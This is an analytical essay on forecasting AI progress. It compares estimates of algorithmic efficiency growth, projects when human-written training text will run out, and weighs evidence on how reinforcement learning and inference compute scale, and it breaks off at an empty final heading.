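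Catch-up can be much faster. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. This was possible only because someone had already trained BERT.

Catch-up also looks fast when the first model to reach a level used more compute than it needed. About a week after xAI released Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a similar score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had probably used far less compute, but methods had not improved that much in a week.

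Forecasts of what the best models will achieve depend on frontier progress. Catch-up rates are more useful for predicting how soon smaller developers will match today's leaders.

### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho and others fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023, covering only pre-training and assuming that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill later argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

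Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons instead. They estimated how much effective compute would have had to grow to explain the longer horizons, then factored out the growth in training compute. This left a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3.5x a year. They used only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to convert horizons into compute.

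Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and used it to estimate efficiency. They assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation shared the same methods and data, so differences in capability came mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To match one year's rise in b through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

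The 6x estimate is sensitive to k. It falls to 4x a year with k from Llama 2 and rises to 20x with k from Llama 3.1. The estimate is higher when extra compute adds less capability, because better methods must then explain more of the improvement.

MIRI estimated catch-up progress from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it tracked over time the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score. The estimates ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year depending on the score, with a median of 16x and a weighted average of about 60x. The method leaves out inference compute, so a newer model that scores well by reasoning for longer appears to need less compute than it does.

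MIRI's post predicted that the compute needed to reach one fairly high score would fall 20-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. A reader who criticised the method still predicted a similar fall, of about 13-fold.

In 2026, Ho wrote for Epoch AI that his best guess for gains in algorithmic efficiency was 10x a year across all training, including post-training, though he said he might give a different number on another day.

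| Estimate | What it covers | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x (95%, updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5x | 2–37x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Frontier models | 6x | 1–50x |
| Ho and colleagues, least compute for each level | Catch-up | 10x | 2–400x |
| MIRI, same approach | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–200x (80%, around an overall guess of 20x) |
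| Epoch AI, Ho's judgment | All training | 10x | 2–50x (80%) |

Several methods provide fairly good evidence of rapid improvement, but the exact rate is poorly established. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the gain at about 3x or 4x a year, but one of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Most of the higher estimates include catch-up or newer kinds of training, so they don't show that the lower ones were wrong about pre-training.

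### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Because their gains overlapped, the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold saving over an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

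The exception was the Transformer, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the gain from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data, and that gain increases with scale too.

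Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. Those two changes contributed 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

Some measured progress may therefore come from using an old discovery at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that grow in size and compute but share the same "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because the mixture-of-experts models are always about twice as efficient.

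If training compute grew 4.1x a year, the historical pace that Gundlach and colleagues use, efficiency growth of 63% a year would mean that efficiency rises with roughly the cube root of compute. Efficiency would then grow only about 27% a year if compute doubled annually, and not at all if compute stayed constant.

By contrast, statistical tests in *Algorithmic progress in language models* suggested that changes in how performance scales with compute had contributed very little. But compute and methods improve together in historical data, which makes it hard to tell a gain that grows with scale from one that grows with time, so controlled experiments are better evidence on this point.

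However, the experiments were small. The largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling Transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study stops at 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

### The ideas-production equation

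Economists have a standard way to model how research effort turns into better technology, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is the compute that developers use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.

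The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is below 1, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work, the rate less than doubles.

The exponent β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant amount of compute produces the same percentage gain every year, while if β is 1, it produces the same absolute gain, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Studies of other fields, from agriculture to computer chips, put β above 0.

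Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

As A rises, g_A falls, and as E rises, g_A rises. If E grows at a constant rate g_E, then g_A itself changes at the rate:

λ × g_E − β × g_A

Growth is steady when this equals zero:

g_A = (λ ÷ β) × g_E

If efficiency grows faster than the steady rate, ideas become harder to find more quickly than extra compute can offset, and growth slows. Growth picks up if it is below the steady rate, so it settles at that rate from any starting point.

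These are continuous growth rates. Efficiency's yearly growth factor equals the yearly growth factor of E raised to the power λ/β. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute for experiments grows 4x a year, efficiency grows 4^0.95, or 3.7x, a year. If compute growth slows to 2x a year, efficiency growth eventually falls to 1.9x.

With λ at 1, half of that slowdown would arrive within about seven months and three-quarters within about 16 months, so better methods would offset slower compute growth only briefly.

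Compute is the only input to research in this model, so in the long run algorithmic progress normally slows by the same proportion as compute growth. An earlier calculation treated that proportional slowdown as an extreme assumption.

That is a strong simplification, and Whitfill and colleagues also give a version that includes researchers. It uses estimates for OpenAI, with labour weighted at about two-thirds and compute at one-third, and staff growing 1.6x a year. In that version, slowing compute growth from 4x to 2x a year would lower efficiency growth only from about 2.1x to 1.7x. But if compute slowed because investors had pulled back, companies would probably hire fewer researchers too.

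### Steady research or rare discoveries

People who expect efficiency to keep rising attribute its growth to research effort, which is still increasing. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3x a year. On this view, efficiency growth will slow only as much as growth in those inputs does, and AI systems may supply some of the research labour.

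Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Slower growth in compute would reduce the benefit of changes like the Transformer and make the next such change harder to find. An idea that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, so a developer without enough compute to test it at that scale may drop it.

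Recent progress doesn't fit the scale explanation very well. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho says capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. At the measured rate of 10x a year, methods would have improved about a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have broadly similar designs. Ho doubts that data and scale fully account for such a large gain, and this is also a reason to doubt the estimate.

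The evidence for rare discoveries is stronger. The Transformer alone accounts for most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. They also cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though those models cost more to run. Two large jumps several years apart are too few to establish a reliable trend.

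If progress depends on such jumps, forecasters could err in both directions when input growth slows. They would overpredict progress in the years between discoveries if they had extrapolated from a jump, and underpredict it when the next jump came, even if compute had grown as they expected.

### What the range means for forecasts

Suppose a forecaster assumes that training compute will grow 5x a year and efficiency 3x, but compute growth then falls to 2.5x, Epoch AI's current figure for growth in new chip capacity. The table shows the error in a three-year forecast of effective compute at different rates of efficiency growth within Ho's 80% range.

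| Actual efficiency growth per year | Actual effective compute growth per year | Forecast after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5x | 27x too high |
| 3x | 7.5x | 8x too high |
| 6x | 15x | Correct |
| 10x | 25x | 5x too low |
| 50x | 125x | 580x too low |

Over three years, halving the yearly growth factor of compute changes the result by a factor of 8, while the uncertainty about efficiency changes it by a factor of more than 15,000. The forecast is right only if efficiency grows 6x a year.

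The table also assumes that efficiency growth doesn't depend on compute. Suppose efficiency growth had been 10x a year and slowed in proportion to compute, as in the ideas-production equation without labour. It would fall to about 3.7x a year, and the same forecast would be about 4x too high instead of 5x too low. Even a forecaster who knew the current rate exactly couldn't predict the direction of the error without knowing how strongly that rate depends on compute.

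The contribution of better methods to capabilities is less uncertain than these numbers suggest. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would have contributed about 0.3 of that, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Their very high estimates of efficiency growth result from low estimates of how much capability each tenfold increase in compute adds, so the two errors partly cancel.

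Better methods may account for anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths of the improvement in AI capabilities. If their share is near a fifth, most of the improvement comes from compute, and a compute slowdown would slow progress a great deal. If it is near nine-tenths, a compute slowdown would have little effect unless methods also improved more slowly.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell when efficiency growth has changed, because they can't measure it without knowing how much compute went into each new model. If AI progress slowed next year, public data might not show whether developers had used less compute than expected or had found fewer improvements to their methods.

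## The supply of training data

Some of the gains that researchers measure as better methods come from better training data. But the largest source of that data, text written by people, grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while compute for pre-training grows fourfold a year. If developers run out of text, extra compute may improve their models less, even if they can buy all the chips they want.

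### How much text a model needs

Developers measure text in tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 English words. The compute for a training run is roughly:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2022 Hoffmann and others found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a budget. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model. Putting that ratio into the formula gives:

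tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6)

For 10^27 FLOP, the amount that OpenAI's earlier trend implied for GPT-5, the result is a model with 2.9 trillion parameters trained on 58 trillion tokens. Because the need for text grows with the square root of compute, it rises by only about 2.2x a year when compute grows 5x a year. Actual datasets grew at a similar pace between 2010 and 2024, about 2.4x a year.

### How much text there is

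In *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out within about two years. It assumed that about half of such text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which put the total at around 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, and that models could train on the same text several times with little loss. According to Epoch AI, the first finding raised its estimate of the stock fivefold, and the second by a further factor of two to five.

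The revised estimate came out as Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), *Will we run out of data?* It starts from the raw amount of text online:

| Source | Median, in tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| All pages that search engines index | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and messages | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

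Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. They then assumed that training on the same text repeatedly could increase the effective stock up to fivefold. They estimated this stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

| Forecast | Kind of text | Median date of exhaustion | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
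| 2022, from past growth in datasets | High-quality | Mid-2024 | 2023–2025 (90%) |
| 2022, from expected compute | High-quality | Early 2024 | 2023–2025 (90%) |
| 2022, from past growth in datasets | Low-quality | 2032 | 2028–2039 (90%) |
| 2022, from expected compute | Low-quality | 2040 | 2034–2048 (90%) |
| 2024, both methods combined | Effective stock | 2028 | 2026–2032 (80%) |

The 2028 estimate assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule for the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Many use a higher ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At five times the Chinchilla ratio, the text would run out in 2027.

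Nothing yet contradicts the 2024 estimate. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion in 2025. If the largest datasets have kept growing 2.4x a year since then, they now hold about 160 trillion tokens and will reach 300 trillion around the middle of 2027. But developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders have little way to check the AI100 panel's view that new high-quality data is already running short.

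### Why sparse models need more

The Chinchilla rule comes from dense models, which use every parameter for every token, whereas mixture-of-experts models are sparse and use only some. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that sparser models learned to predict text better with the same compute. The best of them had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. Because the compute needed for each token depends on the active parameters, a developer can train such a model on more tokens with the same compute.

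Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) works out what this means for the supply of text. From Abnar and colleagues' measurements, Nesov concludes that a model with an eighth of its parameters active needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. With one thirty-second active, it needs about 6 times as many. Meta had found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its large dense Llama 3, so he arrives at 120 and 240. With these ratios, the formula gives the following needs, in trillions of tokens:

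| Training compute | Chinchilla rule (20) | Dense, as Llama 3 (40) | One-eighth active (120) | One thirty-second active (240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 58 | 82 | 141 | 200 |
| 4×10^27 FLOP | 115 | 163 | 283 | 400 |
| 5×10^28 FLOP | 408 | 577 | 1,000 | 1,414 |

Nesov thought a run of 4×10^27 FLOP was possible in 2026. At the highest ratio, it would need 400 trillion tokens, twice what five passes over a dataset as large as Llama 4 Scout's would supply. A run of 5×10^28 FLOP, which he placed in 2028 or 2029, would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens.

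If pre-training compute grows 5x a year, his argument brings the shortage forward by only about a year and a half. Raising the ratio from 20 to 240 means that a given stock of text runs out at one-twelfth of the compute, and compute grows twelvefold in that time. Pre-training may also be behind his schedule, since Josh You expected no new run of even 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

Developers can also make their models less sparse. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning needs more data per parameter than memorisation does, and that denser models preserve reasoning better when data are limited. A denser model gets less out of each unit of compute, so a shortage of text would at first make progress require more compute rather than stop it.

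### Using the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is another pass over the old text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about:

passes = 2.7 × (tokens processed per parameter)^0.24

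That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed pool of text, extra compute eventually makes the model worse. Chai and Xiong predict that this happens beyond 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes for a pool of 500 million tokens.

A better training recipe can raise the limit. Kim and colleagues greatly strengthened weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small so that it memorises less, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited compute. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which gave a further gain equivalent to having 1.3 times as much text.

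If the need for text grows 2.2x a year, cutting it fivefold postpones the shortage by about two years. However, Kim and colleagues' main experiments used only 200 million tokens, while Llama 4 Scout's dataset was 200,000 times larger, and Chai and Xiong's largest model had only 2 billion parameters.

Developers could also keep enlarging their models without adding text. Epoch AI estimates that with 300 trillion tokens, this could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before gains level off. The estimate may be optimistic because it relies on the Chinchilla formula, in which a shortage of text hurts small and large models equally. Xu and colleagues found that a shortage hurts large models more. Forecasters who extrapolate from the same formula could therefore expect too much progress once text is scarce.

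### Text written by models

Models can produce text on the scale of the web. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, a rate of 36.5 trillion a year. But Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence on training with such text as mixed. Models trained repeatedly on model output can start to produce more uniform and less realistic text, though including human text in the training data helps.

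*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) describes a more encouraging experiment. Two models with 8 billion parameters were each trained for 40 billion tokens, using 10 billion tokens of documents. The first made four passes over the documents, while the second made one pass over a longer version with model-written reasoning added. The first levelled off or improved slowly, but the second kept improving, especially in mathematics. Some of this gain may be distillation from the model that wrote the reasoning, which would make it catch-up rather than frontier progress.

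### Images, private text and paid experts

Counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. Even if all of it were as useful as text, adding it would only quadruple the stock on the indexed web, enough to cover less than two years of growth in demand. Private messages and closed social platforms could add another year and a half. But training on them would seriously violate users' privacy, and competing companies control different parts of the data.

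Paying people to write can't replace the web either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers do buy data, and Fortune (2024) described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure high-quality sources. Small amounts can be valuable for training a particular skill. Nesov cites a study in which 1,000 worked examples of reasoning brought ordinary models to about the level of models trained with reinforcement learning. Developers publish little about the expert data they buy, so it is hard to judge how much they gain from it.

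Tasks with automatic checking, which reinforcement learning uses in coding and mathematics, avoid the need for human answers altogether.

### Too little text or too little to learn from

Training signal is the information in data that makes a model better at something. Developers can have trillions of tokens and still lack signal for the skills they want a model to learn. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English as areas where data is acutely scarce.

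A reader of Nesov's post argued that very large datasets may contain much less information than their size suggests. Ten thousand descriptions of different churches, for example, may mostly repeat the same lesson about how to analyse a building. Another reader replied that extra text still helps because many facts and ideas are rare. Some may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens, so a dataset must be very large to include them often enough.

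Training signal can also be plentiful without human text. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues consider model-generated data most promising in subjects like these, where a computer can check the answer, and are less sure it will work elsewhere.

A shortage of text would therefore probably affect some skills much more than others. Progress could continue in mathematics and programming while slowing in work that computers can't grade. Forecasters who rely on benchmarks might not notice the slowdown.

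### Whether forecasters expected a shortage

A lack of data has not visibly slowed measured progress. In November the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was above its recent trend, and the dip in training compute with GPT-5 had other known causes. But a shortage of text may have made reasoning training more attractive, and benchmark scores can't show how much faster models would have improved with more text.

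Taken at face value, the 2022 forecast was too low. Under the Chinchilla rule, 10 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 3×10^25 FLOP, and the 40 trillion that Meta used in 2025 would be enough for 16 times as much compute.

But few people seem to have expected a shortage that severe. In their 2022 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later gave a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data. Hypermind's forecasters made their MATH predictions, the most famous miss, in 2021, before the Chinchilla rule existed, so an expected data shortage can't explain much of their error. There appears to be no record of what other forecasters assumed about text.

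The supply of training data could become a bigger source of underprediction, because the idea that text will run out around 2028 is widely known. Forecasters who predict a slowdown for that reason will underpredict progress if substitutes work, even if the text runs out on schedule. But the error in the 2022 forecast is not a good reason to dismiss the new date. That forecast was too pessimistic because of filtered web pages and repeated passes over the same text, and the 2024 estimate already includes both. To keep pre-training advancing as it has much beyond 2028, developers will need to get more from each token or find a new source of data that works at the same scale.

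## Scaling reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning needs problems, a way to check the answers and a lot of compute, but not human text on the scale of the web. Developers began to use it heavily in 2024, together with models that reason at length before answering, and AI progress sped up at about the same time. Bio Anchors had no term for either. The fading argument depends on whether these two methods permanently raised the pace of progress or gave a large gain that developers can't repeat.

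### Learning from checked answers

In a common version of RL, a program marks each of a model's attempts at a problem right (1) or wrong (0). Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, describe how training then weights each attempt by comparing it with the rest of the group:

weight = (mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25, so training reinforces each right attempt with a weight of +1.73 and discourages each wrong one with −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

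The program grades only the answer, so the model can write anything before it. Attempts in which the model checks a step or gives up on a bad approach tend to succeed more often, and training reinforces those habits. A model trained this way can make good use of much longer reasoning.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) tries to separate the effect of RL training from the effect of longer reasoning. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the older model that Anthropic probably started from. RL gave a noticeable improvement even when both models reasoned at the same length, but most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer. A developer pays for RL once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

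### The change of pace in 2024

Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Comparing two models in Epoch AI's table of scores isolates part of the difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, a month later. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a gain of more than a year's progress at the slower pace. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, the RL that produced this gain cost about $1 million, while leading developers often spent tens of millions pre-training a single model.

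More pre-training produced smaller gains. GPT-4.5, a very large non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6, only a point above o1-mini, a small model released five months earlier.

A forecaster who started from June 2024's best score of 130 and added 6 points a year would have expected 142 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. This kind of error fits premise 1, because a new input arrived that wasn't part of the old trend. But that input can't explain the MATH miss, which came more than two years before o1.

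The date of the change is less certain than the two slopes suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* fits the same index with a single break in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Growth rises at that break from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Either something besides reasoning models contributed, or the data are too noisy to date the break to within a few months.

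Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models got a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. But WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and there was only a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures, however, rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works best.

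Epoch AI also couldn't separate the causes, because developers scaled up RL, spent more compute on each answer and trained models to write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

### Why the gain might not repeat

RL compute could grow quickly because it started from almost nothing. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. Nobody outside the company knows the absolute amounts, and estimates for more open developers vary widely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the figure at about 20% for R1 and under 1% for one of Nvidia's reasoning models. Nvidia's model was also trained on R1's output, so it probably needed less RL.

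If RL starts with 1% as much compute as pre-training and a developer increases it tenfold every four months, RL compute matches pre-training compute after two steps, or eight months. The table continues the tenfold steps from there, with pre-training held at 1 unit. The last column gives the time each step would take if total training compute grew 5x a year.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total | Time needed at 5x a year |
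|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x | Under 1 month |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x | 4–5 months |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x | 13 months |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x | 17 months |

The first two steps hardly strain a developer's budget. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as training compute as a whole.

Josh You made this argument for Epoch AI in 2025. He expected RL compute to catch up with that of the largest training runs by 2026, and its growth then to slow to the general rate, which he put at 4x a year. He wrote that progress in reasoning models "may slow down after this point as well". He also thought that developers might run short of suitable hard problems. But progress could continue after compute growth slowed if most of it so far had come from better data or algorithms.

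### Little information per attempt

Ord gives two further reasons to expect trouble. The first is that a model learns very little from RL for the compute used. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and get a single mark, which carries at most one bit of information. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, the mark carries about 0.08 bits on average. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

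Hard problems require more attempts. At a 1% success rate, 16 attempts have only a 15% chance of including a right answer, while 512 attempts have a 99% chance. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, extra attempts helped on hard problems mainly by producing these rare successes.

RL needs a lot of compute because it provides little information, but that doesn't mean its returns shrink faster. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute to teach a model the same thing, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic compute axis and keep the same slope. The slope would flatten only if each unit of compute taught the model less and less as training went on, for instance because harder tasks need longer attempts.

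### How Ord reads OpenAI's charts

Ord also argues that it takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. OpenAI has published few details of its training, so he works from charts it showed when launching its models. Several of these charts use AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Chart | What it plots | What Ord reads from it |
|---|---|---|
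| o1 launch, first panel | AIME score against RL compute, over a 100x range | 33% to 66% |
| o1 launch, second panel | AIME score against inference compute, over a 100x range | 20% to 80% |
| o3 launch | AIME score during the RL training of o1 and o3, over a 10,000x range | 26% to 88% |
| o3 launch | o1 and o3 at different lengths of reasoning | o3 needs about a third as many tokens |
| GPT-5 launch | o3 and GPT-5 on software and science questions | GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens |

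On the o1 charts, each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16.5. Going from 20% to 80% through RL would therefore take 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4,300. The longer o3 curve gives a factor of about 7,400. Ord's 10,000 is a round number on the high side, but in both cases RL needs nearly twice as many orders of magnitude as inference.

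The comparison of o1 with o3 is consistent with this. OpenAI used ten times as much RL for o3, which helped about as much as reasoning three times longer. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord doesn't know how much RL GPT-5 received. He notes only that the gap would fit another tenfold increase.

Ord then extends the comparison to pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which by Ord's ratio means about a million times as much RL compute. He estimates that by late 2025 developers had already increased RL compute a millionfold without more than doubling the cost of training. The next millionfold increase would multiply that cost by a million. He expected room for another tenfold or hundredfold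 increase in RL compute, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes through longer reasoning, but it calls the evidence for the 10,000x figure thin. Ord took slopes from a handful of points, on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the compute axis. (He did find a later version of the o1 chart that gives relative amounts, and it confirms the 100x range.)

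A more serious objection is that the slope can change. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute carefully when RL was a tiny part of the budget, and methods have probably improved since. Epoch AI points to Khatri and colleagues' experiments, in which the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a standard one. If frontier developers achieved the same, a tenfold increase in RL would help about as much as a tenfold increase in inference, and the penalty Ord found would disappear. But the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it's hard to know whether frontier developers have matched that result.

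Epoch AI argues that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5–10x a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

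Those two findings are compatible, because matching last year's capability can become much cheaper even if setting a new record remains expensive. Falling prices also help developers keep lengthening the reasoning. If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of five each year, they can use five times as much reasoning per answer as the year before without raising the price.

Recent evidence on actual costs also counts against Ord's view. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that more than half of the capability gains of 2025 might have come from extra inference, which would soon make AI more expensive than people. By July he had largely withdrawn the argument, after Redwood Research found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more than a few years earlier, but mostly because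 people were giving them bigger jobs. This is one analysis of one benchmark. If it's right, a company could let a model think 30 times longer on an important task and pay about what a person costs, but it could make that increase only once.

### Controlled experiments on RL

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large public study of how RL scales, using more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They found that a model's success rate on new problems of the same kind follows an S-curve:

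share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When B is 1, a developer gets 9% of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The middle of the curve looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so anyone who extrapolates from it will overestimate later gains.

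Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and the results up to 100,000 hours stayed close to it. But that is only a doubling of compute, and the dispute about frontier models concerns factors of ten or more.

Each curve's ceiling holds only for one model and one set of problems, so it doesn't show that RL was a one-time gain. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling in several ways. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning also raised it, although early progress was slower. The largest effect came from using a bigger model, which surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

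Cheng and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 from about 120,000 hours of experiments on three models. As the budget grew, making more attempts at each problem gave better results, but only up to a point. On one set of problems, they tried as many as 2,048 attempts per problem, but 512 gave the best results. They argue that such a limit is expected when the starting model and the problems stay the same, just as making a model larger stops helping without more data.

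A developer who trains a larger base model or collects new problems can therefore start on a new curve. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview represented roughly six months of progress in three months, after which the pace returned to normal. Wiblin thinks the likely reason is a much larger pre-trained model, reportedly with around five times as many parameters as its predecessor. If RL needs larger base models to keep producing gains, those gains depend on the chips and text needed for pre-training.

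### The record so far

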